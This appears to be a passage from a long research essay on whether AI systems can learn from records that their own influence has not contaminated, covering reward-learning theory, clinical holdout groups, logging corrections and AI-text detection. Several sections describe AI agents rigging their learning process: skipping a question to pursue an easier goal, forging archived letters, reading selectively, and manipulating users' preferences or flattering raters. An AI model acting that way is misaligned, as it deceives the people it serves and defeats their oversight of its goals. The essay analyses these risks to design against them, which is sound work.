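Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when a learner can steer its own goal in this way. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because banking is the easier goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning process riggable.

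The formal definitions use three symbols. R is a possible goal, μ is a possible world (including how each parent would answer) and h is the history of what the agent has done and seen. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each goal has the form:

P(R | h) = the sum over all worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right goal in world μ, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is right in that world.

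A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected goal, which is the average of the possible goals weighted by their probabilities. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because looking for evidence can't shift a belief in a chosen direction on average, and so can't shift the expected goal. Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks there is a 50% chance that both favour banking. Asking either parent will move that figure to 0% or 100%, but the average of the possible results is still 50%.

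An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Each goal then has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on whom the child asks. No single value of P(R | μ) can describe that world, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

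An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it scores by losing. The process is unriggable because the chance that the program's goal will be a win for white is 50% with or without the swap. But the program does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

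A riggable learning process can lead an agent to avoid learning altogether. In one experiment on a small grid, an agent could walk to either parent to ask about its goal, to some money (the goal for a banker) or to a stethoscope (the goal for a doctor). Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent was certain of this, but its learning rule gave each goal a 50% probability until it asked. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking, which scored 4.9 under its own learning rule but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

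Armstrong and colleagues illustrate such a process with a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the agent has to pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can open the envelope but can't change what the person wrote. If it has to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own.

Designers could also require the agent to pursue the goal that the person would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. This process is uninfluenceable too, because a note written by the agent is not evidence of what the person would have written. The goal would be both clean and current, but nobody can read it, so it has to be estimated, like any record of what would have happened without a system.

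### The argument for relying on the past

An AI system can gain by changing people's answers only if its goal depends on answers it can change. It can't change what people wrote or chose before it existed, so if its goal depends only on those records, it can't make the goal easier to achieve by flattering, deceiving or pressuring anyone. Feedback from current users lacks this protection because the system can influence what they say.

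A second reason to prefer records from before deployment applies even to a system with no incentive to manipulate anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of N − 1 people and one AI adviser, all trying to estimate the same fixed quantity. The people take their own measurements and also learn from the AI, which learns from them. Nobody accounts for the AI's estimate already including their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

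Let a be how much the AI trusts each person's opinion and b how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will settle on a wrong answer if:

(N − 1)ab > 1

Otherwise the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1 for the group to go wrong. If the AI learns nothing from its users, a is 0 and the loop disappears. In logs of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the range of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions. Such a loop would produce this drop, but the range sometimes grew over time, so the evidence is mixed.

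### How a system could steer a fixed record

Suppose a foundation tells an AI system to spend the foundation's money as its late founder wished. The founder left two boxes of letters, all written before the system existed. Nobody can change what the founder wrote, but there are at least three ways the system could still influence what it learns from the letters.

An AI learning a founder's preferences from archived letters could edit the archive. It would probably read scans in a database, and if it gained write access, it could change them even if they were meant to be read-only. A system that followed whatever the files contained would gain from forging a letter, while one that correctly treated its goal as what the founder wrote would not. Keeping the paper originals, or a copy the system can't reach, makes forgery easier to detect.

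The system could also read selectively. Suppose the letters in one box favour scholarships and those in the other favour a hospital. If the system treats the first box it opens as final, it is like the child with two parents. Both answers are already fixed, but the system still chooses its goal by choosing where to look. To prevent this, the foundation has to decide beforehand which letters count and how to weigh them.

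Finally, the AI could influence how people interpret the letters. If the founder wanted to help "the poor of the town", someone has to decide who counts as poor today. If the AI asks the trustees, it could persuade them to adopt a definition that makes its work easier. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make the process uninfluenceable, people have to settle a great deal in advance, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean.

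A foundation that did all this would lose the chance to correct its own mistakes. It might well make some, because an uninfluenceable process can still have a bad goal, such as doing the opposite of what the founder wanted.

The founder is dead, so the system can't change the founder's mind. Most systems, however, serve living people. If such a system learns from a fixed record, it has no incentive to change the record, but it may still have a reason to change the person it serves.

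### Eight ways to count changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, and it may have helped change her mind.

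In their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the AI can change a person's preferences. At each step t, the outside world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action a, after which both states may change. A person in state θ gives the step a score of R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the new state of the world. Ordinary models use one scoring function throughout, but here the same person can score the same step differently at different times, so a developer who wants to add up the scores has to choose which θ to use.

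The choice doesn't matter if one course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If no course of action meets that test, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. Each version of Bob would also want the AI to follow his own preference when deciding what to show the other version.

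Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with its own rule for whose preferences count:

| Notion | Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours any influence the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and can still favour influence |
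| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave them to develop as they would have without it | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
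| Privileged reward | One set that developers consider correct | Developers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

With real-time reward, Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100. The video changes him, and he scores each later one at 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist yields a net gain in reward by the third step. With final reward, the gain is immediate because his original objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can favour answers that flatter or mislead them.

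ParetoUD avoids this by requiring that every version of the person consider the AI's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the AI must not choose one when another is better for some version and no worse for the rest. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because any other policy would be worse than doing nothing for one of the two Bobs.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so more complete or cleaner records would not remove these difficulties.

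### What it costs to follow the earlier self

Learning from old records is closest to initial reward, since it uses the person's earlier preferences to judge everything that happens later. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the start and then works towards it over many conversations. If Charlie begins by approving of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. His early answers are free of the chatbot's influence, but following them could keep him from getting better.

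Regular retraining might not help. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos and draw him back if he began to lose interest. If asked again later, he would probably say he wanted more.

Even a fixed goal that the AI can't influence can give it a reason to change the person in ways the goal doesn't mention. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An AI that follows his original wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now scores every step at −10. The same can happen under natural shifts reward, the notion closest to the envelope whose contents would have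 been written without the agent.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate how far an assistant's outdated picture of its user could hold that user back. In their model, conditions in society change at speed v, and people adjust their values towards what suits the new conditions at rate w. Each assistant keeps a moving average of its user's past values, which it updates at rate r, and pulls the user back towards that average with strength k. If conditions change steadily, the user's values end up behind them by:

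(v/w) × (1 + k/r)

Without an assistant, k is 0 and the lag is v/w. By default, k and r are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. An assistant that learned a tenth as fast would make the lag 11 times as long as it is without an assistant. If the assistant never updated its picture, r would be 0 and the user would fall further and further behind.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions. People recovered quickly with k = 0.1, but with k = 0.5 they remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. These results depend on assumed rates of influence, since the researchers did not measure how strongly assistants influence real users. The researchers also treat keeping up with society as a benefit, although they acknowledge that resisting a change can sometimes be a moral necessity.

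In the model by Qiu and colleagues, an AI that learns from its users causes the error, but in the work by Tomašev and colleagues, faster learning reduces it. Qiu and colleagues assume a fixed truth, while Tomašev and colleagues assume one that changes. Old records therefore suit a fixed goal better than one that has to follow people's changing values.

### Preferences that are not yet settled

Records of preferences can be unreliable even when they are only a few days old. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up repeatedly. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when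 it involved more trade-offs.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each person's choices. Their main method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Errors for the least consistent group also tended to increase as people made more choices after training, which looks like the training data going stale.

A change in people's answers could also be noise. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of what they value, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers often can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.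 Time-decay weights make sense if people have thought the matter through, but they would give extra weight to answers people gave when they were tired.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the idea that people already have a full set of preferences that could be recorded. They draw on research in psychology and economics showing that people form many preferences while choosing, using tools and dealing with others. If that is right, even complete old records may not contain a person's preference on a question they had never considered.

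One possible reply is that people may already care about how they will reach their later views. Someone could write today that an AI should follow whatever they would conclude after a year of study without pressure from the AI. But the AI can't look up that conclusion, just as it can't read the note someone would have written in its absence. It would have to estimate the conclusion or let the person spend the year reflecting, and it might influence them during that time.

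Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD, which they expect would often recommend inaction in practice. They consider influence unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they want to limit how a system may change people. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, requires that people looking back with their final preferences be reasonably satisfied with what happened. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would be satisfied. Kanwal and Tran would combine it with other limits, including protection against manipulation, but their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they haven't tested on a working system.

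### Extrapolating from centuries of text

If old records show how values were changing, a learner might be able to correct for the records' age by projecting that change forward. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of tests for this idea. They worry that AI systems trained on today's opinions will entrench today's moral mistakes, just as a system trained in an earlier century might have defended slavery.

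They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on text from that period. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of the past. They converted each model's answers to thousands of questions about morality and world views into 19 numbers, which can be used to measure how close an AI's values are to those of a given century.

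One test measures how well an AI keeps up with values as they change from century to century. Another gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries, which the AI hasn't yet seen. In the last test, the AI's outputs also become training data for the simulated people, so the AI and the simulated people influence each other.

Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. The simpler one is to retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other is to estimate future preferences from the trend so far and train the AI on those estimates. For instance, if 60% of people approved of a punishment in one century and 40% in the next, a straight-line projection would give 20% for the century after that.

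Extrapolation brought little benefit. On the prediction test, the best score was 31.7 for simple retraining and 31.3 for extrapolation. When the AI and the simulated people influenced each other, extrapolation scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. Looking further back for the trend sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and the differences are too small to show which approach is better.

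The stand-ins also represent historical people poorly. They are modern models with some extra training, so they may keep modern views. Qiu and colleagues found that they reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the text is in English. The scoring treats closeness to later centuries as progress, so if values had become worse, an AI that predicted the decline would have scored well.

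Even with better stand-ins, extrapolation could correct only for changes that continue an earlier trend, such as the traffic growth the council estimated. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs may strengthen existing moral ideas without producing new ones. Someone projecting the values of 1900 forward might have predicted wider support for women's suffrage, but could hardly have predicted today's views on data privacy. Nobody can check how often such projections would have been right, because there is only one human history to learn from.

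## Ways to collect new records free of the system's influence

Since projecting old records forward is unreliable, an organisation may prefer to collect new ones that its system hasn't influenced. It can keep some people away from the system, log what the system did and correct for it, or filter out whatever the system wrote. Any of these could produce data that are clean and current, but only under assumptions that often fail.

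### Holdout groups

A hospital can create a holdout group by picking some patients at random and not giving their doctors a risk score for them. The doctors can still order any test or treatment. The hospital then retrains the score on the holdout patients alone.

Such a group can separate the two causes that the hospital with the ageing sepsis score couldn't tell apart. In that example, 40 in 100 patients went into shock when the score was new, and 15 in 100 do now. Suppose that 30 in 100 similar patients in the holdout group go into shock:

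drift = holdout group − archive = 30% − 40% = −10 points

contamination = exposed patients − holdout group = 15% − 30% = −15 points

The first comparison is between patients treated without the score at different dates, and the second is between patients treated at the same time with and without the score. If the holdout group had only 100 such patients, chance would typically move its 30% figure by 4 or 5 points.

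The holdout group has to be set up deliberately. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as that group. Doctors may have left those patients untreated because they looked well.

Doctors who use the score every day may also learn which patients it tends to flag, and use that knowledge when treating patients in the holdout group. A health service can reduce this effect by withholding the score from whole hospitals or areas, chosen at random. But a few hospitals may not represent the rest, and patients' care then depends on where they live.

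### How large the group should be

A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as:

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the total number of patients, and n is the number held out. The average loss per patient, which could be measured in deaths, cases of a disease or money, is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n held-out patients. As n grows, k₂(n) falls more and more slowly.

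If k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score and a sets how fast the score improves with data, the total is lowest near:

n* ≈ √(aN/(k₁ − c))

A health service with four times as many patients therefore needs a holdout group only twice as large.

The score also goes stale between updates, so a larger service gains by updating more often. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost, now counted as the excess over a perfect score, can then grow only as fast as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients a year. To achieve this, both the size of each holdout group and the number of updates a year grow as N^(1/3). Each part of the cost then grows at the same rate:

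- The number of patients held out each year grows as N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3).
- The error from training on a limited group falls as N^(−1/3) per patient, so over N patients it grows as N^(2/3).
- The error from staleness also falls as N^(−1/3) per patient, because the time between updates shrinks at that rate.

With 1,000 times as many patients, the total cost is 100 times as high, so the cost per patient is a tenth of what it was. If the service never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose care the score has influenced, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the number of patients.

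The proof assumes that the world changes gradually and that a more accurate score always leads to better care. The N^(2/3) rate also depends on frequent updates. If the score is updated on a fixed timetable, the total harm from using an outdated score grows in proportion to N, even with a holdout group. Some scores can't be updated quickly. QRISK3, for example, predicts heart disease and strokes over ten years, so a new holdout group would take ten years to provide complete outcomes.

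Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure that can endanger mother and baby. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. The researchers imagined a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, in which doctors treat the 10% of women at highest risk and update the score every five years, so N is 400,000.

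The best holdout group had 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years was 8,172. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gave a group of 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size evidently matters little near the optimum. The researchers advise erring toward a larger group, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

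The paper gives the rate of pre-eclampsia without a score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another. On those figures, holding out 10,271 women would lead to about 17 to 32 extra cases among them. All these numbers are rough because the researchers had no access to the original patient data and used artificial data instead. They also describe aspirin as leaving 63% of the risk, but their formula leaves 37%.

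### The objection to withholding a useful score

Even 17 extra cases are hard to defend to the women concerned. Doctors are supposed to use whatever helps their patient, and a holdout group prevents that. A clinical trial can justify treating people differently because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that this justification is missing here. If the score helps, the held-out patients lose by not having it, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it. Ansari and colleagues add that the problem gets worse once a score becomes part of standard care, because patients without one may also receive fewer resources.

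Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout group also harms people. The hospital must then keep a score that is going out of date or retrain it on contaminated records, and either way every later patient gets a less accurate score. A holdout group limits the harm to a small number of people, who can still have any treatment their doctors recommend.

Asking patients for consent would meet part of the objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a score retrained on their data could work badly for the groups that volunteered least. Without consent, the sample stays random, but Chislett and colleagues warn that not asking could damage trust in the health service.

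The reply is more convincing for some scores than for others. Chislett and colleagues contrast two that are in use. SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see the scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so withholding one is unlikely to do immediate harm. Epic's sepsis model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need treatment at once. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout group indefensible for this model, even with consent, because the patients are too ill to give it freely.

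Unfortunately, an inaccurate score also does the most harm when the danger is immediate, so holdout groups are easiest to justify where the hospital needs them least.

Introducing a score gradually avoids some of this conflict. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions that used a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics start using a tool at different times, in random order. Clinics that haven't started yet serve as the holdout group, so nobody has to give up a score they already had. However, no holdout group remains once the last clinic has started.

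### Logging and correcting

A hospital that can't withhold its score can record each patient's score, what staff did next and what happened to the patient. It can then try to calculate what would have happened without the score.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can respond by arranging a follow-up appointment. Suppose the log for 1,000 patients shows the following:

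| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 800 | 200 |
| Patients with a follow-up | 80 | 150 |
| Patients without a follow-up | 720 | 50 |
| Patients without a follow-up who returned | 72 | 20 |

The hospital wants to know how many of the 1,000 patients would have returned if none had received a follow-up. Of the 770 who didn't receive one, 92 (12%) returned. This rate is too low an estimate for all 1,000, because doctors arranged follow-ups for most of the high-risk patients.

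Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by letting each patient without a follow-up also stand in for similar patients who had one. The weight is 1 divided by the probability of not having a follow-up. That probability was 0.9 for patients with low scores and 0.25 for those with high scores, so the weights are 1.11 and 4:

72 × 1.11 + 20 × 4 = 80 + 80 = 160

The corrected estimate is 160 in 1,000, or 16%.

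The method fails if doctors arrange a follow-up for every patient with a high score, because no high-scoring patients without a follow-up are left to represent the group. It is also unreliable if nearly all of them get one. If only 2 of the 200 had no follow-up, each would have a weight of 100, and a single return to hospital would change the estimate by 10 percentage points. Feng and colleagues note that the problem is more likely when the score is accurate. Doctors have good reason to follow an accurate score, which leaves fewer high-scoring patients without a follow-up.

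Weighting also fails if doctors act on something the log doesn't contain. Suppose the 50 patients with high scores and no follow-up were those who looked well, and only 25% of them returned. If 45% of the other 150 would have returned without a follow-up, the true figure for all 1,000 patients is still 16%, but weighting gives 13%, and no one could detect the error from the log alone.

The probabilities may also change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that it is hard to predict how doctors' trust in a score will develop, so weights based on last year's behaviour may be wrong this year.

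Randomly deciding who gets a follow-up would make the probabilities known and remove hidden differences between the groups. It would also raise the ethical objection again, this time about withholding care. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, randomising helped detect a decline in the score's performance sooner only when the decline affected the option doctors rarely chose.

Even a correct weighted estimate may not be the one the hospital needs, because it gives the risk with no follow-up at all, and some patients would have had an appointment even without the score. Ansari and colleagues therefore estimate how much the score changed the overall rate of bad outcomes. They multiply the effect of the treatment by the share of patients who now receive it, then subtract the same product for the period before deployment.

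Take the earlier example in which a score flags 200 of 1,000 patients and treatment saves half of those who would deteriorate. Only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorate, so the warnings look poor. Suppose nobody received the treatment before, all 200 flagged patients receive it now, and it lowers their risk by 20 points. The score has then reduced the overall rate by 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points. Since the flagged patients are a fifth of the total, their own rate fell by five times as much, and the corrected figure is:

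20% + 4%/0.2 = 40%

This is the share who would have deteriorated without the treatment.

In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the score raised the treatment rate by up to 16 percentage points. The uncorrected share of correct warnings was then wrong by about 65%, while the corrected figure stayed close to the truth. The correction requires an estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can confirm that this estimate accounts for every relevant difference between patients. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, a single prediction per patient, and scores that influence doctors only through warnings.

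Logging is less intrusive than withholding a score, but Chislett and colleagues report that most of the UK's health services lack the digital systems to do it properly. A record of the treatment also doesn't show how much the score influenced the decision, and the doctor may not know either. Web text usually has no log, so developers who want clean text try to identify and remove what chatbots wrote.

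### AI-text detectors

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, then corrected the results for the detectors' errors. By the end of that period, about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text.

Their main detector was a free model from the company Pangram. It caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts in test collections and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Suppose a developer uses it to filter 1,000 current English pages:

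| | Pages with AI text | Human pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 328 | 672 |
| Removed | 238 | 30 |
| Left | 90 | 642 |

Of the 732 pages left, 90 contain AI text, or 12%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

share of AI text left = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of pages with AI text before filtering, s is the share of those pages the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags. If AI text spread to 60% of pages and the detector stayed the same, 30% of the pages left after filtering would contain it, nearly the same share as in unfiltered English pages today. In other languages, where the detector caught only 36% of AI text, filtering would reduce the share from 17% to about 12%.

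The result depends mostly on how much AI text the detector misses. In Bestvater and colleagues' survey for the Pew Research Center, the same free model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that rate, the developer would lose 7 human pages instead of 30, but 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text.

A better detector helps more. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught about 87% of the AI texts in one English test collection. With those error rates, about 6% of the filtered pages would contain AI text. But Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford to run the model on only a small sample. Most of the AI texts in that collection also came from models of about 2023, so the detector may catch a smaller share of the text from current models.

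Adding a second detector helps less than the error rates suggest, because some AI text is hard for both to detect. On the same collection, the free Pangram model and another detector, Binoculars, each missed about 28% of AI texts. If their errors were unrelated, about 8% of the AI texts would get past both, but about 13% did. On real web pages, Binoculars appeared to do little better than chance.

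Filtering also changes what kind of human text remains. The free model wrongly flagged as AI-written 5.2% of old .com pages, 2.2% of old .edu pages, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues suspect that its results sometimes depend on a website's template instead of the writing. The AI text that gets through is the text the detector scores as most human.

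### Watermarks and signatures

Developers can make AI text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as the model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words written by a person, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, give or take 7. A count of 140 would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

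Testing for a watermark can produce far fewer false alarms than a detector that judges style, but it finds only text from models that carry the watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and thorough rewriting can remove it. If watermarked models wrote 60% of the AI text on English pages and the test caught all of that text, about 16% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, a higher share than after filtering with the free detector.

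Signed provenance attaches evidence of origin to records that people want others to trust. A camera, a writing program or a publisher adds a cryptographic signature to a file, along with details of where it came from. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. This solves the problem of false dates if the signer is honest, but it doesn't show who composed the words. A person can paste a chatbot's answer into a writing program that then signs it. Most human writing has no signature, so a developer who accepted only signed text would have a small collection from an unusual group of writers.

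None of these filters would remove a "delve" that a podcast host had picked up from a chatbot.

### Influence on people who never use the system

A holdout group has a similar gap, because its members don't use the system but live among people who do. Suppose the rate of shock among held-out patients fell from 40% to 30%, and 4 of those 10 points came from nurses who had learned to spot early sepsis from warnings about other patients. The hospital would count those 4 points as drift, so it would calculate a drift of −10 points and a contamination of −15, when the true figures were −6 and −19.

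Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried by this. They argue that a permanent change in how staff work can be treated as ordinary drift. That is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know the risk under its current routine care, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have happened if the score had never existed, such as a regulator judging its total benefit.

Logging has the same limitation, because inverse-probability weighting normally assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave spillover between people to future work.

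For chatbots, indirect effects may make up much of the total effect. More than a billion people use AI, and those who don't are unlikely to be typical of everyone else. Like volunteers for a holdout group, they chose themselves, and they may differ in age, education, language or attitudes to technology. A company could have withheld its chatbot from a random group before release, but people in that group could have used a competitor's.

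People who never use chatbots still read AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites contain AI text, and that about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites do. Someone who reads only those sites can still hear chatbot vocabulary from colleagues, teachers and podcast hosts.

Researchers could look for more isolated people, or withhold a new system from a whole town or country so that fewer of its effects reach the comparison group. But the more isolated a group is, the less it resembles the population the records are supposed to describe. A village without internet access might provide clean recordings of how people speak today, but few of its residents would have had reason to use new terms like "vibe coding".

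## Whether any period of records stays both clean and relevant

The trouble with isolated groups points to a more general worry, that one day records will be either clean or relevant but never both. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Records made before some date are clean.
2. Records made after that date become steadily more contaminated.
3. Clean records steadily lose their relevance, and AI hastens the loss.
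4. Nothing can make new records clean again.

If all four are true, old records will eventually be too stale to use and new ones too contaminated. This claim goes further than the break-even date, which shows only which records are less wrong. Suppose the city council can accept an error of 0.2 minutes in its bus times. On the quiet street, records from before the navigation app go out of date by 0.01 minutes a month, so they are good enough for 20 months. The newer records are always wrong by 0.25 minutes. After 20 months, the council has no usable window, meaning no period whose records are accurate enough on their own. If it can accept an error of 0.3 minutes, the newer records are always accurate enough, even though they are contaminated. A pessimist has to show that both errors will grow beyond what people can accept.

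### Machine influence before ChatGPT

Software was shaping records years before ChatGPT, which is an obvious objection to calling older records clean. Search engines encouraged padded recipes, recommendation systems influenced what people read, and programs wrote earnings reports. Machine translation may have changed the text of the web even more. Free translation tools have been online since 1997, and *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found signs of their output throughout Common Crawl pages from December 2017 to February 2020.

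Thompson and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of one another. Sentences found in only two languages scored about 75 on an automatic measure of translation quality, while those found in eight or more scored about 68. This suggests that machines produced most of the widely translated sentences. In the ten languages with the least text, the average translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most. They conclude that machine translations make up a large part of web text in the less common languages.

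Much of the original material was poor too. When the researchers looked up a sample of widely translated English sentences about conversation and opinion, most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners. Someone had probably published the articles, then translated them in bulk, to earn advertising money. The evidence is indirect, because the method doesn't identify any particular sentence as machine-translated. Common Crawl also follows links from a page to its translations, so it may collect too many of them.

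A linguist who assumed that people wrote all the text from before 2022 could therefore be badly wrong about one of these languages. But records are clean only with respect to a particular system. If the target is language as it would be today without chatbots, it should include the effects of search engines and translation tools, which would exist anyway. The pessimist's argument requires only that records be clean with respect to the system in question, and records from before its deployment are. No single cutoff date makes records clean with respect to every system, and the cutoff for free machine translation is so early that the web had little text in most of the affected languages.

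Even for language models the boundary is slightly blurred, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated some web text before 2022. Visokay and colleagues treat the amount as negligible, and their results support this, since Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged almost none of their older pages.

### How much of the web AI now writes

Visokay and colleagues also provide the most thorough evidence that later records are becoming more contaminated. From 5.1 million pages in 71 crawls, they estimate that the share containing AI-written or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026, when it was about 24%.

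The increase was uneven across websites. The researchers ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many well-connected sites link to. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's website, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group. The two least central groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain little of the gap.

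Other researchers have counted different things. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of English pages that a detector flagged, and a separate figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages as they first appeared in the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 dated English articles. He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for whole sites consisting mostly of machine-written prose.

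| Source | What it counts | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
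| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and colleagues | English sites, mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | 21% |

### Why the estimates differ

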